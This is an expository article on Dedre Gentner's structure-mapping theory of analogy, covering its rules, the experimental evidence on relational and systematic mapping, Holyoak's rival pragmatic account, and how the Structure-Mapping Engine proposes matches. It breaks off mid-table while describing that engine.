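# Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy and its limits for machine reasoning

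## What is an analogy, and what must a theory of it explain?

Structure-mapping theory is an account of how people understand analogies. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published it in 1983, and since 1986 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built reasoning programs on it. Its central idea is that an analogy matches the relations within two situations and ignores what the things in them look like.

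Gentner (1983) introduced the problem in *Structure-Mapping* with the statement that an electric battery is like a reservoir. Both store potential energy and release it to provide power. It would not improve the analogy if both also tended to be cylindrical, and it does not matter that a reservoir is enormous and full of water while a battery fits in a pocket. A theory of analogy must explain why size, shape, colour and substance do not count here, since they count for a good deal in ordinary judgments of likeness. Two batteries, for example, are alike partly because they have the same size and shape.

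Gentner calls the familiar side of the comparison, here the reservoir, the *base*, and the side it should help someone understand, here the battery, the *target*. (Some authors say "source" instead of "base".) To follow the analogy, a hearer has to pair items in the base with items in the target. These pairings, called *correspondences*, let the hearer use knowledge of the base to draw conclusions about the target. For example, Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, discuss a comparison that Sterman and colleagues at MIT use to explain carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The atmosphere is like a bathtub, and emissions correspond to water running in from the tap, while the removal of carbon dioxide corresponds to water running out through the drain. People know from experience that the water level falls only if more water leaves than enters. Applied to the atmosphere, this means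 that the amount of carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions, which the learner may not have known. A statement carried over in this way is a *candidate inference*, with "candidate" indicating that it might turn out to be false.

People also know that a bubble bath is enjoyable, but they don't conclude from the analogy that they should add bubble bath to the atmosphere. The puzzle about the battery's shape therefore also applies to inferences. Hearers effortlessly ignore most of what they know about the base.

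### Retrieval, mapping and evaluation

Reasoning by analogy involves several distinct tasks. *Retrieval* is being reminded of a suitable base, as when a new problem brings an old one to mind. *Mapping* is working out the correspondences between the two and drawing the candidate inferences. *Evaluation* is judging the result. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) is the main description of the program that computes mappings according to Gentner's theory, and it lists several things a reasoner might judge at this last stage. These include how much structure the two sides share, how much new knowledge the analogy offers, whether the inferences fit what the reasoner already knows about the world, and whether they bear on the reasoner's current purpose.

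There is good experimental reason for separating retrieval from mapping. In a 1980 study that Gentner and Smith summarise, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a very difficult insight problem, and only about 10% solved it. A second group first read a story on a different subject whose solution was analogous, and about 30% of them succeeded. When the experimenters added a hint to try using the story, the figure rose to about 90%. Most people had therefore remembered the story and were able to apply it. It just hadn't occurred to them. (The hint also gave away that the story was useful, so it may have spared people some of the work of evaluation as well.)

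Mapping an analogy is also separate from evaluating it. Gentner compares understanding an analogy with understanding a sentence: "Man bites dog" is clear even though the event is unlikely. If people could interpret only analogies whose conclusions they already found plausible, they would never learn anything from one. But a clear analogy can lead to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have living creatures too. The similarities Reid listed are real, but they are weak evidence for life on those planets.

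Structure-mapping is mainly a theory of mapping. Falkenhainer and colleagues left retrieval and application to other work, and they built in only structural standards for judging an analogy. They limited the theory's scope because they thought progress on analogy programs had been slow partly because researchers ran distinct problems together. Mapping is also the only stage that every analogy requires. For example, after a US judge ordered Microsoft in December 2002 to include a rival's version of the programming language Java with Windows, a commenter on the web asked whether every six-pack of Coke should now include a can of Pepsi. Readers did not have to search their memories for a base, since the commenter had supplied one, but they did have to see that Coke stood for Microsoft.

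### Two sizes of analogy

Many people know analogies best from aptitude tests, where they take the form A:B::C:D, read "A is to B as C is to D". These are called *four-term* or *proportional* analogies. According to Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025), early psychological research concentrated on analogies of this kind, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ____". In the 1980s the field moved on to comparisons between whole situations, in part because of problem-solving experiments like Gick and Holyoak's.

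The reasoner's task differs between the two kinds. In a four-term analogy, the order of the terms fixes the correspondences, pairing A with C and B with D. In 1:3::3:9, an example from Gentner and Markman (1997), the solver does not pair the two identical 3s, because the first is the larger number in its pair and the second is the smaller. The solver only has to find a relation that holds on both sides (and, in a test, the missing term). With the bathtub and the atmosphere, the hearer has to find the correspondences among many objects and many interdependent relations, but also stands to gain more, since the analogy may lead to a new claim about how the target works. Gentner devised the theory with analogies like this one in mind, but meant it to cover four-term analogies too.

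### Writing a situation down

To say precisely what an analogy preserves, one needs a way of writing situations down that shows which parts are things and which are relations between things. Gentner's notation comes from logic. Imagine three billiard balls, x, y and z. The first ball collides with the second, and this causes the second to strike the third. The balls are the *objects*. A *predicate* is a term that describes one or more items, which stand in brackets after it and are its *arguments*. A predicate with a single argument is an *attribute*:

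LARGE(x)

A predicate with two or more arguments is a *relation*:

COLLIDE(x, y)
STRIKE(y, z)

Arguments need not be objects. They can be whole statements, and a relation between statements is a *higher-order relation*:

CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)]

The last line contains the two before it. Drawn as a tree, with each predicate above its arguments, it looks like this:

```
             CAUSE
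            /     \
      COLLIDE     STRIKE
       /   \       /   \
      x     y     y     z
```

Falkenhainer and colleagues define the *order* of an item so that it measures how much structure lies beneath it. Objects have order 0. The order of a predicate is one more than the highest order among its arguments:

order of P(a₁, ..., aₙ) = 1 + max[order of a₁, ..., order of aₙ]

COLLIDE(x, y) therefore has order 1, as does LARGE(x), while the CAUSE statement has order 2. Putting that CAUSE statement inside another relation, such as IMPLIES, would give a statement of order 3. (First-order and second-order logic use "order" in a different sense.) On the tree, order is the number of steps down the longest path to an object. An explanation with many layers gives a tall tree, whereas a list of unconnected facts gives several short ones. Without the CAUSE statement, the description of the billiard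 balls would include two events but not the fact that one caused the other. Gentner's theory gives special weight to relations that are connected by higher-order relations.

Some descriptions also need *functions*. Unlike attributes and relations, which are true or false, a function has a quantity or a thing as its value. For example, PRESSURE(beaker) stands for the pressure in a beaker, and it can be an argument in a statement such as GREATER-THAN[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)].

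The line between attributes and relations is less firm than the notation suggests. Gentner and Markman point out that one can record a ball's redness as an attribute, RED(ball), as a function, COLOR(ball) = red, or as a relation, COLOR(ball, red). LARGE(x) also seems to imply a comparison, since a large mouse is large for a mouse. Gentner addressed this difficulty in 1983 by requiring a relation to hold between things inside the situation under discussion. If ball x is larger than another ball in the situation, that is a relation, but if it is only larger than the typical ball, that is an attribute. More generally, Gentner wanted the notation to capture how a person construes a situation, which logic alone does not settle. Two people can therefore write down the same facts differently, and a theory whose rules treat attributes and relations differently will then give different results.

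### Why counting shared features is not enough

When Gentner wrote, psychology already had an influential theory of likeness. Amos Tversky had proposed it in opposition to an older view on which objects are points in a mental space and similar objects lie close together. Distance is the same in both directions, but as Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, showed, similarity is not. People judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky replaced the points with sets of features. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b, the similarity of a to b is

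S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features the two objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. Shared features raise the score and unshared ones lower it. When α and β differ, the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a.

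Tversky illustrated the idea with block letters, using their straight lines as features. E has four lines, F has three of those, and I has only the upright. If every line counts as 1 and every weight is 1, E and F score 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, E and I score 1 − 3 − 0 = −2, and F and I score 1 − 2 − 0 = −1. So E resembles F more than it resembles I, and I resembles F more than it resembles E, which seems right.

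Gentner accepted in 1983 that counting shared features worked as an account of plain similarity, but argued that it failed for analogy. For example, the relation "twice as great as" holds on both sides of 3:6::2:4 and of 3:6::200:400. By most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, so people would find the first analogy better if they judged by counting shared features, but they do not.

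A defender of Tversky could reply that a list of features was never meant to include everything a person knows about an object. In Tversky's account, people compile a short list for the task in hand, and the prominence of a feature changes with context. Someone who hears that a battery is like a reservoir may therefore just leave shape off the list. But then the explanation lies entirely in how people choose the features, and the formula only adds up the result. On similes such as "Mr. X resembles a bulldozer", Tversky suggested that people scan the features of the bulldozer for those that could apply to a person, and wrote that the nature of this process "is left to be explained".

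Better feature lists would also fail to capture "twice as great as", which is a relation between two numbers and not a feature of 6 alone. One could give 6 the feature "twice 3", but 4 does not have that feature. One could give both 6 and 4 the feature "twice its partner", but that depends on the relation and the pairing that the feature list was meant to avoid. Gentner complained that such lists handle the attributes of objects well but can barely express relations between objects, let alone relations between relations.

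Replacing shared features with shared relations is not enough to solve the problem either. A spiderweb is like a fishing net because each stays still and traps prey that enters it. As Gentner and Markman note, both are also smaller than the Taj Mahal and smaller than the Kremlin, and the list is endless. These are real relations, but they add nothing to the analogy. A theory of analogy must therefore explain which shared relations matter without assuming that the point of the comparison is known in advance, because people often understand a new analogy without that help.

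Gentner later withdrew the concession about plain similarity. By 1997 Gentner and Markman held that ordinary comparisons also involve lining up relations. Their example was Lucas, a 25-month-old with a toy that had six coloured doors and a matching key for each. When Lucas found a seventh key, a white one, he asked, "Where the white door?" The keys closely resemble one another, as do the doors, yet the question makes sense only if Lucas had noticed how each key went with its door. One anecdote cannot settle the matter, but it shows how a comparison that looks like simple matching can depend on a relation.

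### The appeal to AI researchers

AI researchers also wanted a theory of analogy, because a program that could use analogies could apply what it knew about one subject to another, without a programmer having to spell out the second subject from scratch. Patrick Winston's *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* describes a system meant to do this, and gives the example of learning Ohm's law from knowledge of water pipes. Ohm's law says that the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the resistance. For an ideal fluid, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, so a learner who knows the pipe equation and which quantities correspond can write down Ohm's law.

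Programs that draw analogies existed before any program implemented Gentner's theory, but Falkenhainer and colleagues found the earlier work disappointing. Many papers described programs that worked on a few carefully chosen examples, and did not specify the algorithms well enough for others to reproduce them. Better programs would also be useful to psychologists, because an experimenter can only guess what a human subject already knows about water or heat, but can know exactly what information a program has and change one assumption at a time to see the effect.

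For both purposes the theory had to consist of rules that a machine could carry out, and a machine can't use a rule such as "choose the appropriate relations". Gentner considered this rule and rejected it because appropriateness is hard to define and analogies can convey inappropriate ideas as well as appropriate ones. Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, that is, on whether a predicate is an attribute or a relation and how the statements nest inside one another. Once someone has written the two descriptions, a program can apply the rules to plumbing or case law without knowing anything about either.

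## What does structure-mapping theory claim, and do people reason that way?

Gentner's 1983 theory consists of three rules for interpreting an analogy. Suppose a hearer has paired the objects in the base, b₁, b₂ and so on, with objects in the target, t₁, t₂ and so on. The hearer can then turn any statement about the base into a statement about the target by replacing each b with its partner t. The rules determine which statements to treat in this way:

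1. Discard attributes. A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
2. Try to preserve relations. R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
3. To decide which relations to preserve, choose systems of relations. R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₂, b₃)] becomes R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₂, t₃)], where R′ is a higher-order relation.

The third rule, the *systematicity principle*, is that people are more likely to carry over a relation that belongs to a connected system than an isolated one, provided that the system can also hold in the target.

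Gentner described the pairing of objects first only to keep the presentation simple. A complex analogy has many more relations than objects, and listeners can use the matching relations to work out which objects correspond.

### The solar system and the atom

Gentner's main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. Someone who hears the analogy might know these facts about the base:

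```
YELLOW(sun)
MASSIVE(sun)
ATTRACTS(sun, planet)
REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)
MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)
HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)
```

Rule 1 removes YELLOW and MASSIVE, so the hearer does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow or massive. A nucleus weighs almost nothing, but it is still more massive than an electron. Rule 2 alone would keep all four relations, so the hearer would also conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. People take the analogy to mean that the nucleus is more massive than the electron but not that it is hotter, even though both statements have the same form: each compares two objects in one quantity.

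According to rule 3, the difference lies in what else each relation is connected to. MORE-MASSIVE-THAN belongs to a system that also includes the attraction between the two bodies, the distance between them and the fact that one revolves around the other. A change to any of these affects the rest. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Gentner expressed these dependencies as equations:

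```
F = G·m(sun)·m(planet) / R²  =  m(planet)·a(planet)  =  m(sun)·a(sun)
```

F is the force of gravity, G a constant, R the distance between the bodies, m a body's mass and a its acceleration. The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more. For the atom, the equations are

```
F = k·q(nucleus)·q(electron) / R²  =  m(electron)·a(electron)  =  m(nucleus)·a(nucleus)
```

where q is electric charge and k is another constant. Temperature appears in neither line. If the sun cooled, the planets would keep to their orbits, so HOTTER-THAN stands outside the system and does not carry over. Hearers don't have to know the equations for this to work. Gentner assumed that even a vague sense that force, mass and motion are connected would lead them to favour relations from that system.

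The solar system and the atom do not match perfectly, because mass produces the attraction between the sun and a planet, while charge produces the attraction between a nucleus and an electron. A hearer who inferred from the analogy that mass attracts the electron to the nucleus would be wrong.

HOTTER-THAN also belongs to a causal system, because the sun warms the planets. A hearer might well think of this, and the theory then needs the condition that the system can hold in the target. Most people know of nothing in the atom that corresponds to the warming of a planet, and the system of forces and motions is larger anyway. The result therefore depends on how much the hearer knows about the solar system and the atom, and on how much of that knowledge comes to mind.

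### Heat is like water

Gentner's other example shows how rule 3 can pick out useful knowledge without any instruction to look for it. The comparison "heat is like water" can help to explain why a warm house loses heat in cold weather. Suppose the hearer knows two things about water:

```
AND[CONTAIN(vessel, water), ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel)]

CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel)}
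```

A vessel contains water and has a lid. If someone punctures a vessel that contains water, the water flows out. In the analogy, the house corresponds to the vessel, heat to the water and the roof to the lid. The hearer learns from the first statement that the house contains heat and has a roof, and from the second that heat will flow out through a hole in the house. The second inference is much more informative.

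Gentner wanted rules that would choose the puncture without requiring analogies to carry over causal knowledge, because that requirement would exclude other kinds of analogy. The relations in an analogy may be spatial, such as UNDER(x, y), or mathematical, such as a proportion between pressure and flow rate. Winston's program counted only predicates in causal chains, which Gentner noted was more restrictive. Systematicity instead favors deeply nested structure. Under the definition of order given earlier, the statement about the lid has order 2 and the statement about the puncture has order 3. Causal knowledge is usually more deeply nested than static description, because a cause links statements that can themselves have parts. A preference for deep structure will therefore tend to select causal knowledge without mentioning causes.

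In the example, PUNCTURE(vessel) has only one argument, so it is an attribute by Gentner's definition, and rule 1 should discard it. But without it, nothing causes the water to flow. Writing PUNCTURE(nail, vessel) instead would avoid the problem, but it would describe the same fact.

All three rules depend only on form, so replacing each predicate with its own nonsense word throughout would not change which statements they select. The rules therefore cannot make up for a poor description.

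### Constraints on the correspondences

The mapping must also be consistent. Three constraints, which Gentner and colleagues developed further after 1983, ensure this.

Under the *one-to-one constraint*, each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target, and vice versa. Gentner mentioned this only in a footnote in 1983 and allowed exceptions, but it became central to the theory. Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel (2005), in *The One-to-One Constraint in Analogical Mapping and Inference*, explain what goes wrong without it. For example, the base might be "Iraq invaded Kuwait but was driven out" and the target "Russia invaded Afghanistan; Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands". If Iraq can correspond to both Russia and Argentina at once, and Kuwait to both Afghanistan and the Falklands, a reasoner could infer that Russia was driven out of the Falkland Islands. This is false, but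 the more basic problem is that nothing in the target connects Russia with the Falklands. The reasoner should choose one invasion or work through the two comparisons separately.

*Parallel connectivity* requires that if two statements correspond, their arguments correspond too. In an example from Gentner and Markman (2005), love leads to a hug in one situation and to an embrace in the other. If the two causal statements correspond, then the two statements about love must correspond, and so must the hug and the embrace. The people (or animals) in the same positions in the statements about love must then correspond too, which pairs Mary with Rover and John with Sarah. Without this rule, a reasoner could match the two statements about love but pair the one who loves in one situation with the one who is loved in the other.

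*Identicality* requires that two relations match only if they are the same predicate. Hug and embrace seem to match even though they are different predicates. Gentner assumed in 1983 that similar predicates like these can be restated as sets of components, some of them identical, because a rule that accepted similar predicates would need a further explanation of what makes them similar.

A mapping that obeys the one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity is *structurally consistent*. According to Gentner and Markman, almost all current theories of analogy include structural consistency, but in some it is a strict rule and in others a pressure that competing considerations can outweigh.

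### Analogy and other kinds of comparison

Gentner used the distinction between attributes and relations to classify comparisons by what carries over from base to target.

| Comparison | Attributes carried over | Relations carried over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | The K5 solar system is like our solar system. |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like our solar system. |
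| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom is a central force system. |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system. |

Analogy and abstraction both carry over many relations and few attributes, but they differ in the base. The solar system, as the base of an analogy, has many attributes that the hearer must discard, such as the yellowness of the sun. A "central force system", as the base of an abstraction, is only a pattern of relations between unspecified bodies, so all of it carries over.

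Another kind is the *mere-appearance match*, in which many attributes carry over but few relations do, as in "a sunflower looks like the sun". Gentner left these matches out of the table because they explain very little.

The boundaries between these categories are gradual. If two situations share relations, the comparison becomes more literal as their objects share more attributes. Metaphors can also fall into different categories. When the poet A. E. Housman said that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat, he meant that a poet stands to poetry as a terrier does to a rat, not that poetry is like a rat. "She's a giraffe" only conveys that someone is tall.

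Gentner conjectured that these categories also describe stages in learning. She and the AI researcher Ken Forbus informally observed one man trying to understand how water flows through a constricted pipe. He first thought of water in a constricted hose, which is a literal similarity. Later he compared the water to a train speeding up and slowing down, and to balls banging into the walls. Finally he arrived at the general principle that velocity rises and pressure falls in a constriction. Gentner suggested that close matches come to mind easily but share so much that the learner can't tell which shared feature matters.

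### Do people prefer relations to attributes?

The theory is also a claim about human psychology, and the 1983 paper summarised some early evidence. People wrote interpretations of analogies such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. Relations predominated in the interpretations, but not in the descriptions the same people wrote of the objects alone. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relational information.

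Gentner did not give figures, but Gentner and Clement (1988) fully report a study with the same design in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*. Twenty students wrote descriptions of 32 things, including cigarettes and time bombs, without knowing that comparisons would follow. They then interpreted 16 comparisons and rated them for aptness. Eight were fillers, and the other eight appeared in their natural order for half the students and in reverse ("time bombs are like cigarettes") for the rest. One sample description of a cigarette included chopped tobacco in a paper roll, with or without a filter or menthol, and lung damage known in some cultures. The interpretation of the comparison included only that cigarettes do their damage after a delay.

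Five trained judges scored the texts from 1 to 5 for relational content and, separately, for attributes. The interpretations scored higher on relations than on attributes for every comparison in both directions, whereas the descriptions of single objects were rich in both relations and attributes. The students found a comparison more apt when its interpretations were more relational (correlation 0.65). Attributes had no significant correlation with aptness (−0.31).

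These correlations rest on only 16 items, eight comparisons in two directions each, and the judges sometimes had to decide for themselves what structure lay behind a sentence. However, when a separate group of 22 untrained students rated individual statements from the interpretations, the correlation was similar, at 0.56. Gentner and Clement also tested the psychologist Andrew Ortony's rival theory that a metaphor conveys features that are prominent in the base but not in the target. They counted features as prominent if people mentioned them early in their descriptions, and found no such pattern in the interpretations. Ortony's theory could still be right if order of mention is a poor measure of prominence.

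### When objects and relations conflict

Cigarettes do not look like time bombs, so nothing about the objects distracts the reader from the relations. A harder test uses a *cross-mapping*, in which similar objects play different roles on the two sides. For example, Jupiter revolves around the sun because the sun is more massive, and the moon Io revolves around Jupiter because Jupiter is more massive. The relations pair Jupiter in the first case with Io in the second, because both are the lighter body that revolves around the heavier one. But Jupiter appears in both cases, so a reader may be tempted to pair it with itself.

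Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, made eight pairs of drawings with this property. In one pair, a woman receives food from a man in the top picture, and a similar-looking woman gives food to a squirrel in the bottom one. The experimenter pointed to the woman in the top picture and asked which thing in the other picture went with her. The other woman was the match by appearance, and the squirrel was the match by role, since it too was receiving food. There were 48 students, 12 in each of four groups, and the groups differed in what they did before or during the task:

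| Group | Share of choices that matched by role |
|---|---|
| Chose a match with no preparation | 42% |
| First rated how similar the two pictures were | 69% |
| Matched three objects in each pair | 60% |
| First studied the pictures one at a time for a memory test | 44% |

Comparing the pictures therefore made people more likely to match by role, while having seen them before did not. The students who matched three objects also chose by role more often than the unprepared group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Rating similarity may just have made people look at the pictures more carefully. To check this, Markman and Gentner ran a second experiment with 72 students, in which one group rated the pictures' artistic merit first. That group matched by role in 39% of its choices, compared with 47% for students with no preparation and 69% for those who had rated similarity.

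Nobody had asked the students to look for an analogy, and Gentner and Markman later used the result as part of their evidence for extending the theory to ordinary similarity. But attributes also had considerable influence. People who did not compare the pictures first matched by appearance more often than not, and even after a comparison, people chose the lookalike nearly a third of the time. Rule 1 therefore describes how people interpret an analogy once they are comparing two whole situations better than it describes how they match things at first sight.

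In the encyclopedia entry on analogy, Gentner notes that even infants can pick up a shared relational pattern, but that young children often attend to striking objects instead. Gentner attributes this focus on objects to a lack of knowledge about relations, while others attribute it to the slow development of the ability to suppress a tempting response.

### Do people prefer connected relations?

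These studies compare relations with attributes, but they do not test systematicity, which concerns the choice among relations. Testing it requires two relations that match equally well, only one of which belongs to a larger matching system. In *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, Clement and Gentner (1989) constructed such cases from fictional worlds so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

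One base passage was about the Tams, creatures that live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. Tams sometimes stop using their underbellies because they exhaust the minerals in one spot and have to move. A grown Tam's underbelly does not work on a new rock because it has adapted to the old one. The target passage was about robots that gather data from planets with probes. The robots also sometimes stop using their probes, and the probes do not work on a new planet, but only one of these facts had a cause that matched the base passage. In one version, the robots stop because they have exhausted the data in one place, and the probes fail on a new planet because they are too delicate to survive the flight. In the other version, the robots stop because their computers overheat, and the probes fail on a new planet because they have adapted to the old one. Each fact therefore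 had a matching cause in one version but not in the other.

In the first experiment, 24 students read both passages and rated from 1 to 7 how well each fact supported the analogy. They gave the fact with the matching cause 6.3 on average and the other fact 4.9. Another 24 students, who had read only the target, rated how important each fact was in the story and gave the two facts 5.2 and 5.3. When the students who had read both passages had to choose one fact, between 67% and 92% of them, depending on the story, picked the one with the matching cause. They mentioned the similar cause in 56 of the 76 cases in which they chose that fact. Sometimes, when they chose the other fact, they justified it with a matching cause that the passage did not contain.

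In the next experiment, Clement and Gentner removed both key facts from the robot story, left the causes in, and asked students for one prediction about the robots based on the analogy. Students predicted the fact with the matching cause 53% of the time and the other fact 12% of the time. Students who had not read about the Tams predicted each fact 12% of the time. This is strong evidence for the theory's account of candidate inferences, because the students had to produce the predictions themselves.

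In a third experiment, students memorised the base passage, since people usually have to work from memory in ordinary life. The effect was weaker, with 53% of predictions against 22%, and one of the three stories showed no preference. On that story, 42% of the students had made an error on a test of the base passage, mostly about the causes. Those who made no errors did show the preference, at 50% against 28%, but there were only 14 of them.

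In Clement and Gentner's experiments, people seem to have preferred connected matches without ruling out the others. The fact without a matching cause still scored 4.9 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. These ratings fit a preference better than they fit Clement and Gentner's description of systematicity as a filter on what people include in an analogy. The experiments used only causal connections, and Clement and Gentner left open whether facts that merely occur together would have the same effect. The theory also implies a preference for mathematical or spatial systems, which needs separate evidence.

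### Do people keep to one-to-one correspondences?

When people are asked directly what corresponds to what, they sometimes pair one item with two. In studies that Krawczyk and colleagues review, Barbara Spellman and Holyoak found this for ambiguous items, but people did not mix the two pairings when they drew inferences. People might build a single mapping in which one item has two partners, or they might build two separate one-to-one mappings and report both. Only the single mapping should lead to inferences like the one about Russia and the Falklands.

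Arthur Markman tested this in 1997 with stories about university departments. People again gave some double correspondences and almost never made mixed inferences. But the mixed inferences in those stories were statements like "because the computer science faculty obtained grants, the music department hired research assistants", which sound odd with or without an analogy. When Krawczyk and colleagues asked 30 students to rate the plausibility of such statements without any analogy, the students gave the consistent ones 6.7 out of 10 and the mixed ones 3.2. Markman's participants might therefore have avoided mixed inferences only because they were implausible.

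Krawczyk and colleagues removed this problem with invented creatures on two planets. When a main creature on the base planet went to find food, its neighbour and its competitor each reacted in a particular way. For example, the neighbour might take a nap while the competitor showed off its speed. Some creatures on the target planet shared one physical trait with one base creature and another trait with a different one, so they could correspond to either. The 32 participants named the correspondences and then predicted how the neighbour and the competitor would react. They had room for several answers and were urged to write down every possible reaction. A mixed inference would take the neighbour's behaviour from one base creature and the competitor's from the other. The researchers also rotated the behaviours across versions of the booklet, so that a pair that was mixed in one version was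 consistent in another.

Participants gave double correspondences but did not produce mixed inferences, which supports the view that people hold two consistent mappings side by side and draw each inference from one of them. The finding is more convincing because Holyoak, a co-author, had developed a competing model of analogy that treated the one-to-one constraint as a preference rather than a strict rule.

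### Holyoak's pragmatic account

Holyoak disagreed with Gentner mainly about the role of goals. In a 1985 account, which Gentner summarises in the encyclopedia entry, Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". On this *pragmatic* account, when someone uses an analogy to solve a problem, their goal guides which parts of the base they map. Form alone would not be enough, because any two complex situations share many structures and a reasoner needs only those that help.

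This account can explain most of the examples that seem to support systematicity. In an earlier conference paper on the Tams and the robots, Clement and Gentner (1988) acknowledge Holyoak's point that the most systematic part of an analogy is typically also the part most relevant to the goal. If someone with a problem about heat thinks of water, the largest structure the two share is the causal link between a difference in level and the direction of flow, which is also what the person needs to know. The fact that people map this structure therefore does not show whether they were following structure or purpose.

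The Tams and robots experiments were a response to this objection. Participants who had read only the robot story saw no difference in importance between the two facts, but those who compared it with the Tams story preferred the fact with the matching cause, even though they had no problem to solve on the robots' planet. Clement and Gentner conclude that structure can guide mapping without a goal. The participants in the first experiment arguably did have a purpose, because they were told to imagine defending the claim that the robots were like the Tams in a debate. But this purpose could favour one fact over the other only if people already thought that connected matches make an analogy better, which is what the theory claims.

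The experiments leave open whether goals influence mapping, since no group had a goal that favoured the unconnected fact. Gentner holds that a person's goals affect how they describe the two situations before mapping and which inferences they consider worth keeping afterwards, but not the mapping itself. Clement and Gentner add that one can treat a plan for reaching a goal as a structure of relations like any other, and so map it by the same rules. This makes the theory simpler, but harder to test against Holyoak's. Suppose an engineer who has to replace worn-out probes reads about the Tams and notices different parallels from those a biologist would notice. The engineer's goal changed the mapping according to the pragmatic account, but changed the description that went into the mapping according to Gentner's. We cannot tell which happened from the choice of parallels alone.

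The two sides later moved closer together. In 1989 Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard published a theory in which structure, similarity of meaning and purpose all affect the mapping at once. Structural consistency is one of its basic constraints, but in their computer model similarity and purpose can override the one-to-one constraint. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about whether purpose has an effect during the mapping itself, and whether it can ever make people accept a structurally inconsistent mapping.

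### What analogy researchers now agree on

In 2025 Gentner wrote that there is general agreement that people align like relations and match objects by their roles in the shared structure. The entry lists seven "hallmark phenomena" of analogical mapping. Four of them are structural consistency, the focus on relations, the preference for systems, and the drawing of candidate inferences by completing the shared structure. The other three are:

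- **Object effects.** Mapping is easier when corresponding objects look alike, and harder when objects that do not correspond look alike, as with the two women in the drawings.
- **Schema abstraction.** Comparing two cases makes the structure they share more noticeable, and people may store it as a general pattern for later use.
- **Alignable differences.** Differences between things that play the same role tend to stand out. For example, after mapping the Tams onto the robots, one is likely to notice that Tams consume minerals while robots gather data.

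Gentner is not a neutral judge of how widely other researchers accept the theory, and she adapted the list from one she and Markman published in 1995. Still, the list includes object effects, which a simple reading of rule 1 would not predict. The entry also names some open disputes, including whether causal analogies need their own processes.

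## How does a program compute a structural mapping?

Gentner's rules specify what an analogy should preserve, but not how to find one. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that does this. Falkenhainer and colleagues first described it in a technical report in May 1986, and their 1989 paper explains the algorithm in enough detail for others to rebuild it. SME is still in use, and Gentner and Forbus (2025) explain the current version with the same example as the 1989 paper.

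The example is another comparison between heat and water. A pipe connects a wide beaker of water to a narrow vial. The pressure is higher in the beaker, so water flows through the pipe into the vial. In the target, a metal bar connects hot coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar from the coffee to the ice. Someone who understands water better than heat should learn from the analogy that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

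### The two descriptions

SME does not work on prose or pictures, so a person or another program first has to write each situation down in Gentner's notation. This is the description of the water:

```
Objects: beaker, vial, water, pipe

CAUSE{GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)],
      FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe)}
GREATER[DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)]
LIQUID(water)
FLAT-TOP(water)
```

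FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) means that water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe. The description of the heat is shorter:

```
Objects: coffee, ice cube, heat, bar

GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)]
FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
LIQUID(coffee)
FLAT-TOP(coffee)
```

The heat description contains the temperature difference and the flow but nothing that connects them, and the analogy should supply that connection. A program that matched things by appearance would wrongly pair the water with the coffee, since both are liquids with flat tops. A program could also match the temperature difference to the difference in width instead of pressure, because the statement that the beaker is wider than the vial has the same form as the one about pressure.

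Like Gentner's rules, SME works on form alone. It has no rules of inference, and it treats CAUSE as just another relation with two arguments. Whoever writes the descriptions has to declare in advance whether each predicate is a relation, an attribute or a function.

### Step 1: proposing matches

Falkenhainer and colleagues use the word *item* for any object, function or statement in a description. The water description has 14 items and the heat description has 10, which gives 140 possible pairs with one item from each. SME uses two rules to generate *match hypotheses*, which are candidate pairs, and it generates only 14 of the 140.

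One rule pairs any two expressions that have the same predicate. It pairs FLOW with FLOW, LIQUID with LIQUID and FLAT-TOP with FLAT-TOP. It also pairs the GREATER statement about temperature with both GREATER statements about the water, since the program doesn't have to choose between them yet. The rule leaves CAUSE unpaired because the heat description has no CAUSE statement.

The other rule applies to the arguments of each existing pair. It pairs arguments in corresponding positions if both are objects or both are functions. The table shows the results.

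| Matched statements | Matches between their arguments |
|---|---|
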